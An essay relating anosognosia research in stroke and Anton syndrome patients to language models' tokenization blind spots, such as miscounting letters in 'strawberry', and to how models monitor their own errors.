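# Can language models detect the gaps left by their own input representation? Lessons from anosognosia research

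## Anosognosia, tokens and the question that joins them

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own neurological deficit that results from brain damage or disease. The best-known form follows a stroke that has paralysed one side of the body (hemiplegia). Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, reproduce a bedside conversation with such a patient, who cannot move their left arm or leg. The doctor asks whether the left arm can move, and the patient says yes. The doctor then asks the patient to reach out with that arm and touch the doctor's hand. The arm does not move, but when the doctor asks whether the patient has done so, the patient answers, "Yes, I have."

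Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have produced similar exchanges. In 2024 many users asked these models how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The models commonly answered two instead of three, and often confirmed the mistake when users asked if they were sure. Newer models mostly get this word right, but the example is now so famous that a correct answer is weak evidence about any other word. The likely cause of the mistake is that models receive text as subword tokens, chunks of text that are each represented by a single number, rather than as letters. The case raises a version of a question neurologists have long asked about patients: can a system detect a weakness that comes from the form of its own input?

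### The condition and its name

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia on 11 June 1914, at a meeting of the Société de Neurologie in Paris, where he described two women with paralysis of the left side. *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke* (Azouvi and Peskine) quotes his account of one of them. Her intellect and emotions seemed largely intact, and she never mentioned the paralysis. When he asked her to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as though he had been talking to somebody else. The other woman told him, "It is not as if I am paralyzed" (quoted in English in Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025, *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*). Langer and Bogousslavsky also note that Babinski left out patients with dementia. This made the syndrome interesting, because a general collapse of the intellect would explain unawareness of almost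 anything.

Babinski singled out anosognosia and named it, but others had described it before him. Viader, in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, traces reports of patients unaware of their own blindness back to 1885, and credits the Austrian neuropsychiatrist Gabriel Anton with the most detailed early descriptions, in the 1890s. The name comes from the Greek for "without knowledge of disease", and Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, thinks Babinski was right that this broad term could cover unawareness of many other disabilities. Anosognosia can also be selective, so that a patient misses one deficit and reports another.

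Psychological denial, unlike anosognosia, is a defence against distressing information. According to StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a reference article for clinicians, a person in denial may well admit the deficit but play down its consequences. Anosodiaphoria, a term Babinski coined at the same meeting, means knowing of a deficit without being concerned about it. For example, a patient in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* mentioned her weak arm only after insistent questioning, and then said "it's hard to make it start moving, but anyway I'm not left-handed."

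Anosognosia and denial are harder to tell apart in patients than in theory. Gainotti thinks that motives play a part in some patients, and Babinski himself wondered whether they did. But the timing counts against denial as a general explanation. Pia and Berti point out that a psychological defence should take time to build up, whereas anosognosia is most frequent just after the stroke and then fades.

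### How often it happens

*The neurological implications of metacognition* (Hulbig, 2026) puts the frequency of anosognosia at 10 to 18 percent of acute stroke patients with hemiparesis, or weakness on one side of the body. The figure is much older than the review. StatPearls credits it to the neurologists Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath, and it makes sense only in the context of their argument.

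Earlier studies had reported rates of anosognosia from 17 to 58 percent. Baier and Karnath (2004), in *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited*, suspected that the studies were using different criteria, and examined 128 acute patients with a standard four-point scale. A patient scores 0 for mentioning the weakness in reply to a general question about complaints, 1 for mentioning it only when the examiner asks about the limb, 2 for admitting it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 for never admitting it. Some researchers had counted a score of 1 as mild anosognosia, but most patients with that score had simply mentioned other problems first, such as slurred speech or a headache. Baier and Karnath concluded that a score of 1 should not count as anosognosia. With that stricter cut-off, the range across their own and earlier samples drops to 10 to 18 percent.

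So the figure holds only for a strict definition, in unselected patients, soon after the stroke. Timing matters most. Vocat, Staub and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found anosognosia in 32 percent at three days, 18 percent at one week and 5 percent at six months. The side of the brain matters too. Azouvi and Peskine cite a Copenhagen study of 566 patients with rates of 36 percent after right-hemisphere strokes and 9 percent after left-hemisphere ones. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because left-hemisphere damage often impairs language and most tests are interviews. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, report that a test built on drawings detects more unawareness in left-hemisphere patients than interviews do. For right-hemisphere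 damage, they give a range of 15 to 54.1 percent across all methods.

A researcher who wants to measure how often a language model is unaware of its mistakes will face the same difficulty. The model could count as unaware if it fails to volunteer a weakness, or only if it denies the weakness when asked directly. These two criteria would produce very different rates for the same model.

### How a language model receives text

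A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the steps. The tokenizer turns a string of characters into a series of ID numbers, each standing for one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Each ID then selects an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training and uses to represent that token. The model computes with the embeddings and with information about their order. Its output is again a series of IDs, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

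Subword tokens are a compromise between single letters and whole words. Splitting text into letters requires only a tiny vocabulary, but it makes every text very long and each unit nearly meaningless. Whole words keep texts short but need a huge vocabulary, which still fails on any word outside it. A common way to choose subword tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a body of text, joins that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers want.

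As a toy example, suppose the training text consists of the word "raw" five times, "berry" four times and "stop" three times. It contains ten different letters, which receive the IDs 0 to 9. When several pairs are equally frequent, the procedure here joins the one that comes first in the text.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token and its ID | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
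| 1 | r + a | 5 | ra (10) | ra·w, b·e·r·r·y, s·t·o·p |
| 2 | ra + w | 5 | raw (11) | raw, b·e·r·r·y, s·t·o·p |
| 3 | b + e | 4 | be (12) | raw, be·r·r·y, s·t·o·p |
| 4 | be + r | 4 | ber (13) | raw, ber·r·y, s·t·o·p |
| 5 | ber + r | 4 | berr (14) | raw, berr·y, s·t·o·p |
| 6 | berr + y | 4 | berry (15) | raw, berry, s·t·o·p |
| 7 | s + t | 3 | st (16) | raw, berry, st·o·p |

Training stops here, with 17 entries in the vocabulary. To encode "strawberry", a word that was not in the training text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the seven merges in the order it learned them. The result is st·raw·berry, and the model receives the numbers 16, 11 and 15.

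Real tokenizers do this with large vocabularies. The one OpenAI built for GPT-4o, o200k_base, has about 200,000 entries and cuts "strawberry" in the same places, into "st" (token 302), "raw" (1618) and "berry" (19772). When the word has a space in front, as it does in the middle of a sentence, it is a single token. According to Roberts and colleagues, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share a tokenizer, but other developers train their own, and the cuts differ. They found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer.

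The number 19772 does not indicate that the chunk it stands for contains two r's. The tokenizer's table holds the spelling, so it can convert tokens back into text, but the model has no access to that table. If the model has information about the letters in "berry", it must have learned it in training, for instance from texts that spell words out. Letter counting is therefore a good candidate for a representational blind spot, meaning a weakness in ability caused by what the input format leaves out or obscures.

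### Doing a task and judging how it went

The model failed twice on the miscounted word. It got the count wrong, which is a failure of competence, and then confirmed the wrong count, which is a failure of monitoring, or judging one's own performance. Hulbig describes a similar division that psychologists make between an object level, which carries out the task, and a meta level, which monitors it.

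The division is useful because, in people, performance and the ability to judge it do not always change together. Hulbig cites experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex made people worse at judging their own performance without making the performance itself worse. Conversely, in early Alzheimer's disease, patients' judgements about their own memory can stay relatively accurate while the memory declines.

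The same difference can be measured in models. Suppose two models each count the letters in 100 words and get 60 right, so a test that records only accuracy can't distinguish them. The first states a 95 percent chance of being correct every time. The second states 90 percent on the 60 words it gets right and 20 percent on the 40 it gets wrong, an average of 62 percent. If overconfidence is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, the first model is overconfident by 35 points and the second by only 2. The first model's confidence doesn't help a user find its errors, but a user who rechecked the second model's low-confidence answers would catch all 40 mistakes.

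### Three questions

When a model miscounts the letters of a word and stands by the result, an experimenter can test whether the information is missing from its input. Typing the word with a space between its letters gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the usual format was the obstacle. The corresponding question about a patient is whether signals from the paralysed arm still reach the brain, and often they do not. Vocat and colleagues found that in the first three days after a stroke, loss of the sense of limb position was the factor most closely tied to anosognosia, although a few patients had one without the other.

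The next question is whether the model holds the information but doesn't use it. A model might have learned the spelling of "berry" and still not draw on it when it counts letters. The weak point would then be the readout, the step by which information inside a system reaches its answer or report. Researchers can look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether, for example, the letters of a token can be decoded from them. Some patients with anosognosia also seem to hold information that they don't report. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes 29 people with the condition whom examiners asked to grab a hand with the paralysed left arm. In at least one examination, seven of them used the good right hand to bring the limp left hand and the examiner's hand together, which suggests that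 they had some inkling that the left arm was weak.

Whether the system knows that it fails has to be judged by something an examiner can check, such as a statement the model makes when asked, or a change in behaviour like spelling the word out before counting. The answer can also depend on whether the question is general or about a particular attempt. A model can write a correct paragraph about why tokenizers make letter counting hard, because its training text contains many such paragraphs, and then give a wrong count with full confidence. Beccherle and colleagues describe patients who accept in general terms that they have had a stroke and may have deficits from it, yet insist that they can move, even after failing to do so. The 2019 study also found the opposite mismatch. All 29 patients had the diagnosis, but when asked whether the left arm had just carried out the request, 13 acknowledged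 that it had not moved. Only nine claimed that it had, so the patient at the beginning of this section is not typical.

These questions can have different answers for the same model and the same task, and the remedy depends on the answers. If the letters are missing, the fix is to change the input. If they are present but unused, a different prompt or further training might get the model to use them. If the model cannot distinguish its correct counts from its incorrect ones, a person or another system has to check them.

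### What the analogy is for

It would be a mistake to say that a model "has anosognosia". Anosognosia results from brain damage or disease, and a patient with a paralysed arm can look back on a lifetime of moving it. A model that works on subword tokens never received letters in the ordinary way, so it has no earlier state to compare with its present one. In that respect it is closer to a person born without a sense of smell than to a stroke patient.

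The comparison is useful because the clinical work suggests hypotheses to test on models. Pia and Berti discuss patients who have lost colour vision without noticing. In some of them, colour vision and awareness of the loss recover together, which suggests that the same brain tissue both perceives colour and monitors that perception. If something like that is true of language models, their confidence should be least trustworthy where tokens obscure the letters, since the check would depend on the same poor representation as the count. If monitoring is a separate process, as the stimulation experiments suggest for people, a model could count badly and still indicate that its count may be wrong. The tests don't depend on whether models are conscious, because they compare a model's output with the number of r's in the word.

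## What neurological patients know and do not know about their deficits

Examiners cannot observe a patient's awareness directly, so they infer it from what the patient says, how the patient rates their own abilities, and what the patient does when a task needs the paralysed limb. These methods often give conflicting results for the same person. Some of the conflict comes from flaws in the tests, but some seems to arise because a patient can be aware of one deficit and not another, or show awareness when asked one kind of question and not another.

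### Grading an interview

Baier and Karnath used a four-point scale from a 1986 paper by Bisiach and colleagues. The scale runs from 0, for a patient who mentions the weakness unprompted, to 3, for one who never admits it. Ten years later Berti and colleagues gave the interview more structure, as Beccherle and colleagues describe. The examiner asks where the patient is, why they are in hospital, how the left arm is and whether it can move. A patient who denies any problem is then asked to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand and to say whether they did it. Finally, the patient rates from 0 to 10 how well they could now perform various actions.

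Such interviews need no equipment and suit patients who can't leave their beds. But a patient who hears the same questions repeatedly may learn the expected answers and so seem to have recovered. Other patients admit that the arm is weak but blame arthritis or an old operation. That answer fits none of the four scores, and some researchers give it 1.5.

It is also unclear whether the scores measure a single thing. A patient who admits the paralysis after failing to move scores 2, which counts as milder than the 3 given to a patient who insists that the arm moved. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, suggest that these patients may have different faults rather than different degrees of the same one. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, found a similar split among 64 stroke patients with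 paralysis. Some unaware patients did not notice a failed movement when it happened. Others noticed but soon forgot, and seemed unable to update their long-term knowledge of their own body. An examiner who waited a few minutes before asking could hear the same denial from both groups.

### Discrepancy scores

Other tests compare a patient's rating of an ability with somebody else's rating, and use the difference as the measure of unawareness. One of these, the VATA-m, consists of drawings of everyday actions. For the arms, the patient rates eight two-handed actions from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe problem), which gives a total between 0 and 24. A carer or physiotherapist rates the same actions. In *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage*, where researchers used the test on stroke patients, a difference of 3.3 to 8 points counts as mild anosognosia, one up to 16 as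 moderate, and anything higher as severe. Here are three invented patients:

| Patient | Own total | Physiotherapist's total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 22 | 19 | Severe |
| B | 18 | 22 | 4 | Mild |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | Aware |

A higher rating on this test means more difficulty, so the table shows the physiotherapist's total minus the patient's, and a positive number means the patient is too optimistic. On a test where a higher rating means greater ability, the equivalent measure is the patient's rating minus the examiner's. This second measure has the same form as overconfidence in a language model, with the examiner's judgement in place of the actual success rate.

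Patients A and C rate themselves identically, but only A is badly wrong. C couldn't score as severe on this test, because even rating every action 0 would produce a difference of only 6. Average scores are therefore a poor way to compare two groups of patients unless the groups are about equally paralysed.

The score also depends on the second rater being right. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* describes a similar test for trouble with everyday tools. It used experimenters instead of relatives as raters because, soon after a stroke, relatives may know little about what the patient can do, and stress and anxiety can affect their judgement.

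### Unaware of one deficit and aware of another

Many patients with right-hemisphere strokes have unilateral neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left. They may leave out the left half of a drawing or the beginnings of words. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, gathered five studies in which researchers had tested the same patients for awareness of their paralysis and of their neglect or visual loss. Three of them give rates for right-hemisphere patients that are easy to compare:

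| Study | Unaware of paralysis or weakness | Unaware of neglect or visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues (1986) | 12 of 36 | 28 of 32 |
| Berti and colleagues (1996) | 9 of 34 | 6 of 10 (reading), 8 of 17 (drawing) |
| Marcel and colleagues (2004) | 12 of 42 | 8 of 16 |

These patients clearly did not lose awareness of all their deficits at once, but the numbers can be explained without separate monitoring systems. A paralysed arm is obvious, whereas even an examiner needs special tests to establish neglect, so neglect may simply be harder for patients to notice.

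A double dissociation, in which some patients are aware of deficit X but not deficit Y and others show the reverse, would be stronger evidence, because neither deficit could then be harder for everybody to notice. Gainotti reports that Jehkonen and colleagues found this pattern in 2000. Of their 57 patients, 10 knew about the weakness of their limbs but not about their neglect, and 2 knew about their neglect but not about the weakness. The argument rests on those two patients, and if the interview wrongly classed 5 percent of aware patients as unaware, it could produce two or three such cases by accident.

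Using data that do not depend on neglect, Marcel and colleagues compared patients' awareness of paralysis with their estimates of their own verbal fluency and short-term memory, made before and after tests of both. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis did not generally overestimate these abilities, so a general habit of self-flattery can't explain their unawareness. Patients can also be aware of one bodily deficit but not another. Bottini and colleagues list patients who were unaware of paralysis in only one limb, and others who knew that one side of the body had lost sensation but not that it had lost movement, or the reverse.

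The same selectivity appears outside stroke. Luzzi, Prata and Gainotti (2025), in *Defective Awareness of Person-Recognition Disorders Through Face, Voice and Name*, studied semantic dementia, which damages the front of the temporal lobes and erodes knowledge of words, objects and people. They asked patients whether they had trouble recognising famous people by face, voice or name, and compared the answers with test scores and carers' opinions. Fourteen patients had mainly right-sided disease and fifteen mainly left-sided. The right-sided group was significantly more often unaware of problems recognising faces, but the groups did not differ significantly for voices or names. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed differences for those two.

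### What patients say and what they do

All the evidence discussed so far concerns explicit awareness, which patients put into words or ratings. *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2010) measured implicit awareness by giving 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. A patient who knows on some level that one hand does not work should start such a task one-handed. Patients with anosognosia tended to start as if they could use both hands. But the task results did not always match the patients' answers on the VATA-m, and feedback could affect the two measures differently.

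What patients say about their deficits and what they do can differ in either direction. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe patients who deny their paralysis but still avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reviews a 2001 study by Hartman-Maeir and colleagues that found the opposite pattern. None of the 17 patients with left-hemisphere damage counted as unaware in an interview, but four did when the researchers had them choose between one-handed and two-handed tasks. A choice is harder to interpret than a statement, however, because a patient might pick the two-handed task hoping to manage it with one hand.

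Reaction times provide a subtler measure. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nardone and colleagues had patients respond to a target while distracting words appeared. Patients who denied their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when the words were related to paralysis, but not when they were neutral. The paralysis-related words evidently meant something to these patients, but this does not show that they knew their own arm was paralysed, because anyone on a stroke ward hears such words every day.

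Larger samples also support the distinction between explicit and implicit awareness. Beccherle and colleagues describe the MUNA, a 40-item test that its developers gave to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. A statistical analysis grouped items that tended to vary together, which produced five groups, and the items on explicit and implicit awareness of movement fell into different ones. Part of that separation may reflect the method, since the test measures explicit awareness through patients' answers and implicit awareness through their observed behaviour.

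### The same question in the third person

The wording of a question can change the answer as much as the method does. Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could do certain two-handed tasks, such as tying a knot, in their present state. They also asked how well the examiner could do those tasks if he were in the patient's present state. Some patients overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's. Both questions mention the patient's present state, so the second gives no extra hint that something is wrong.

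*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (Besharati et al., 2022) tested this more systematically in 17 right-hemisphere stroke patients with anosognosia and 17 without. The patients with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis when questioned from a third-person perspective, both in the group average and in the analysis of individual patients. This does not mean that they became fully accurate. In a second experiment, both groups judged the abilities of another person who played a patient. The perspective of the question made no difference here, and the patients with anosognosia were somewhat less accurate than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

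Another test that Beccherle and colleagues describe suggests something similar. Patients looked at pairs of drawings, one of a one-handed task such as combing hair and one of a two-handed task such as folding a sheet of paper. They judged the complexity of the actions as well as healthy people did. But when asked which task would be easier for them in their current condition, 31 percent of the 73 patients gave distorted judgments. These patients went wrong when applying what they knew about the tasks to themselves.

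### Anton syndrome

Damage to the visual areas at the back of both hemispheres can cause cortical blindness, in which the eyes and pupils still work but the person cannot see. Patients with Anton syndrome are cortically blind but maintain that they can see.

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who had old damage at the back of the left hemisphere and then a large bleed at the back of the right. On admission he couldn't identify objects by sight, although he recognised them by touch. On his fifth day in hospital he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he said he could see. When the doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. Another time he misnamed a watch and insisted he had named it correctly when they corrected him. Late in his stay he acknowledged that his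 vision was poor, but by then he could also recognise objects close to his face, so it is unclear whether his insight recovered separately from his sight. The doctors also could not rule out delirium.

Neurologists call such false reports confabulation. The patient produces a description in place of the missing visual information and believes it, so the patient is not lying. The 83-year-old woman in Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, walked into objects, denied any loss of vision and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

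Blindness alone does not produce Anton syndrome. Most people with cortical blindness do not deny it, according to *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*. The patient in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* could perceive only light after strokes on both sides of the brain, and he did not deny his vision loss. He developed Anton syndrome after another stroke five years later. Denial of blindness does not require damage to the visual cortex either. *Generalized anosognosia, anosodiaphoria, and visual hallucinations with bilateral enucleation* (Rodríguez, Azariah and colleagues, 2024) reports visual anosognosia in a patient who had lost both eyes and had severe injuries to both frontal lobes. However, that patient's unawareness was general, so the case is weak evidence about a monitor specific to vision.

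Some patients who deny a visual loss still process what they cannot report. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who was blind in the upper half of his visual field and denied any problem. He did not deliberately respond to images there, but he reacted faster to an image in the lower half if the same image had just appeared in the blind half. His brain had information about the image, which is different from information about his blindness.

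Less dramatic unawareness of visual loss is common. Michel, Gao and colleagues write in *When visual metacognition fails* that people very often fail to notice the loss of half their visual field. The rates vary as widely as those for paralysis, and for similar reasons. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites one study that found unawareness in 62 percent of patients and another in which 19 percent failed to recognise their defect. In a third, 16 percent of 479 patients did not complain of the loss, though patients may notice a loss without complaining of it.

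### Patients whom interviews leave out

The left hemisphere handles language in most people, so damage to it can cause aphasia, an impairment of speech or comprehension. Studies that rely on interviews usually leave out patients with severe aphasia. Simioni and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that included 640 patients with left-hemisphere damage, 145 of whom were not tested because of language problems or for other reasons.

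Estimates of how many patients are unaware of their deficits can depend more on the patients who could not be tested than on those who were. In a 1978 study, Cutting could not test 30 of 52 left-hemisphere patients because their language was too impaired. Of the remaining 22, 3 (14 percent) were unaware of their paralysis. The rate among all 52 could therefore be anywhere from 6 percent, if none of the untested patients were unaware, to 63 percent, if all of them were. Cutting's rate for right-hemisphere patients was 58 percent, which falls within that range, so his data cannot establish that the two sides differ.

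The VATA-m, a test that uses drawings, can assess some patients whom an interview cannot. According to Simioni and colleagues, a 2009 study by Cocchini's group compared the two in 42 left-hemisphere patients. The interview was usable with 20 patients and identified 2 of them as unaware (10 percent), while the VATA-m was usable with 30 and identified 12 (40 percent). The ten extra patients could account for the whole increase only if all of them were unaware. More probably, the VATA-m also identified some patients who had passed the interview, because its questions are about everyday tasks. Marcel and colleagues found that misjudging the consequences of paralysis is more common and lasts longer than denying the paralysis itself. The two tests therefore measure somewhat different things, so the 40 percent is not a corrected version of the 10 percent.

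### The dispute over the right hemisphere

Babinski wondered in 1914 whether anosognosia was specific to right-hemisphere damage. Simioni and colleagues have since ruled this out by finding unawareness in 12 to 15 percent of the left-hemisphere patients who had been tested. Researchers still disagree about whether right-hemisphere damage causes anosognosia more often or only appears to.

Gainotti's 2026 editorial cites the Wada test as one reason to think the difference is real. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors inject a drug into an artery in the neck, which briefly anaesthetises one hemisphere and paralyses the opposite side of the body. This allows them to test the same person with each hemisphere anaesthetised in turn. In the best-known study, by Gilmore and colleagues, all eight patients remembered the paralysis after the left-side injection and none did after the right-side one. Luzzi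 and colleagues cite the test as showing that very few people are unaware of their paralysis after a left-side injection.

Later studies do not support that. Simioni and colleagues list rates of unawareness of 94 percent after right-side injections and 86 percent after left-side ones in one study, 80 and 59 percent in another, and 66 percent after both in a third. Unawareness was still more common after right-side injections in the first two studies, but by a much smaller margin. A method that relies on recall also counts patients as unaware if they noticed the paralysis at the time and then forgot it.

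Some researchers explain the left-hemisphere cases by suggesting that these patients' brains are organised in mirror image. In 2014, Baier and colleagues found one severe case of anosognosia among their left-hemisphere patients, a right-handed woman with a large stroke and no language problems. Brain imaging showed that her language was in the right hemisphere, so her left hemisphere might have been doing what the right does in most people. Simioni and colleagues reply that handedness, which is related to the side of language, does not predict anosognosia. In a study by Pedersen and colleagues, 95 percent of left-hemisphere patients were right-handed, whether or not they had anosognosia. But handedness is a poor guide to the side of language, as Baier's right-handed patient shows. The mirror-image argument is also circular, because if researchers exclude patients with aphasia, an unusually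 high share of the rest will have language outside the left hemisphere.

Neglect, which is also typical of right-hemisphere damage, does not explain the asymmetry either. Gainotti points out that patients with left-sided neglect still deny the weakness when the examiner holds the limb up on their right. The right hemisphere probably does matter more than the left, but by less than interview studies suggest.

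### One monitoring system or several

Researchers often take these dissociations as evidence that the brain has separate systems for monitoring separate abilities. A single case can show that someone can be blind, oriented and convinced that they can see, but not how common this is, and doctors publish cases because they are unusual. Beccherle and colleagues also note that a patient may answer appropriately and then lapse into unawareness moments later, so conflicting answers to two questions may reflect a change over time rather than separate systems. Researchers would have to repeat both questions, in varying order, to distinguish these explanations.

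Group studies show how common unawareness is and can link it to particular brain damage. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* used scans of 174 patients with right-hemisphere damage to link unawareness of paralysis to damage or disconnection in three systems involved in emotion, attention and planning movement. According to Technology Networks' *What happens in the brain when you go blind without noticing*, Kletenik and colleagues found distinct brain networks for unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis, as well as a shared network centred on areas associated with memory. These findings fit neither a single monitor for all deficits nor a fully independent monitor for each. Group averages can combine patients who are unaware for different reasons, and Marcel and colleagues found no factor, or combination of factors, that explained unawareness in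 all their patients.

Hulbig goes further and argues that monitoring must be separate from the ability it monitors, because patients can plan movements normally and still be unaware of their paralysis. But Bottini and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Berti and colleagues that linked anosognosia to damage in the premotor cortex, an area that helps to control movement. The monitor for the arm could therefore be separate from the monitor for vision but still share tissue with the system that controls the arm.

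Bedside studies of paralysis show that monitoring can survive the loss of movement, because most paralysed patients know that they are paralysed. These studies cannot reveal failed monitoring of a working arm, because a person with that fault would still say, correctly, that the arm moves. Researchers have to create a conflict to expose the fault, as in a 2022 experiment that Beccherle and colleagues describe. Patients looked into a mirror and saw an examiner's hand where their own should have been, while they heard commands to move. When the hand's movement did not match the command, patients with anosognosia had a distorted sense of whether they were causing it, for the healthy hand as well as the paralysed one.

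## Theories of why a deficit goes unnoticed

A theory of anosognosia has to explain why patients fail to notice that they cannot move an arm or cannot see, and why many keep denying it after doctors and relatives have told them and their own attempts to move or see have failed. Most theories explain one of these better than the other. They differ in where they place the fault: in the signals from the limb, in the comparison of those signals with the intended movement, in the route from that comparison to speech, in memory, in the weighing of evidence, or in the patient's willingness to accept bad news.

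### A loss that has to be discovered

In 1990 the neurologist David Levine argued that losing a function produces no immediate experience of loss. Everyone has a small blind spot in each eye, for example, but nobody sees a hole there, and most people learn about it only from a demonstration. On Levine's view, a patient who has lost sensation in the left arm is in a similar position. No signal of the arm's stillness reaches the brain, so the patient has to infer the paralysis from watching the arm or from failures such as dropping a cup. A patient whose stroke has also impaired reasoning or attention may never infer it.

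This "discovery theory" fits the finding by Vocat and colleagues that early anosognosia is associated with loss of the sense of limb position. It also fits how patients judge abilities other than movement. Marcel and colleagues tested patients' verbal fluency and short-term memory, which left-hemisphere damage tends to impair. Patients with left-hemisphere damage overestimated themselves more than patients with right-hemisphere damage did, but they lowered their estimates after taking the tests. They apparently had to try the tasks to find out that they had become worse at them.

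The main objection is that sensory loss and anosognosia can occur separately. *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986) examined 97 patients and found that unawareness and the more basic neurological losses could each occur without the other. Several later studies, including one by Marcel and colleagues, found no correlation between anosognosia and the severity of sensory loss. A defender of the theory can reply that these studies graded sensation on a coarse scale, and that Levine never required complete sensory loss. But if almost any sensory problem combined with almost any cognitive one can cause anosognosia, hardly any stroke patient could count as evidence against the theory.

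### Checking a movement against a prediction

Several theories start from a standard model of how the brain controls movement, which Jenkinson and Fotopoulou set out in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. When a person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel like. A comparator then checks this prediction against feedback from the arm. If the two match, the person has the ordinary sense of having moved. If they differ enough, the person notices an error. Small mismatches go unnoticed even in healthy people, so the sense of having moved seems to depend more on the prediction than on the feedback.

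Kenneth Heilman suggested that patients with anosognosia do not form an intention to move. Without an intention, the brain predicts no movement, so an arm that stays still causes no mismatch. Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert proposed in 2000 that the intention and the prediction are normal but that brain damage or neglect keeps contrary feedback from arriving. Anna Berti and colleagues place the damage in the comparator, which checks the prediction against the feedback. Frith's and Berti's theories can explain why some patients claim that the arm has just moved, because nothing contradicts the prediction, while Heilman's explains only why they fail to notice that it hasn't.

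If Heilman is right, these patients should not try to move. Gold and colleagues tested this in 1994 by recording from muscles on both sides of the chest while people squeezed a grip meter. In control subjects, both sides contracted whichever hand they used. In one patient with anosognosia, neither side contracted when the researchers asked him to squeeze with his weak hand. Berti's group doubted the diagnosis because he could still squeeze the meter a little. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe two later studies, each of a single patient, that found muscle activity when the patient tried to use the paralysed arm. So at least some patients with anosognosia form an intention to move.

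Another experiment tested whether patients can plan a movement of the paralysed hand. Participants saw pictures of a handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and said which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. The researchers compared the answers with how participants actually grasped the handle. For the paralysed hand, they used the good hand's grasps as a guide, since the two hands are mirror images. Answers and grasps agreed about 80 percent of the time in the eight patients with anosognosia, and the ten paralysed patients without it did no better. Both groups were less accurate than 22 healthy people, so a stroke may impair this kind of planning, but the impairment does not explain anosognosia.

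### The rubber hand and the lesion maps

*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested whether an intention to move can override what a patient sees. The study included four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without. Each patient saw a realistic rubber hand and took it for their own left hand. In each trial, the experimenters told the patient to move the hand, said that an experimenter would move it, or gave no reason to expect movement. They then asked, "Did your left hand move?"

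The important trials were those in which the rubber hand stayed still. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to claim that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. When they had expected somebody else to move it, they could correctly report that it had not moved. Patients without anosognosia did not make the false claim in either case. Neglect cannot explain this pattern, because the patients with anosognosia accurately reported a motionless hand in the same place when they did not intend to move it. A general inability to notice contradictions cannot explain it either, because a hand that stays still when somebody else was supposed to move it is also a contradiction.

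The experiment had only four patients in each group, so it does not show how common this mechanism is. Brain activity in other patients also supports the mechanism. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaging study in which patients with anosognosia tried to move. Areas that control movement, in the healthy left hemisphere and the undamaged parts of the right, were more active in these patients than in patients who knew they were paralysed. *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (Berti, Garbarini and Pia, 2015) concludes that a normal intention to move can lead patients to believe falsely that they have moved when the brain cannot compare its prediction with feedback.

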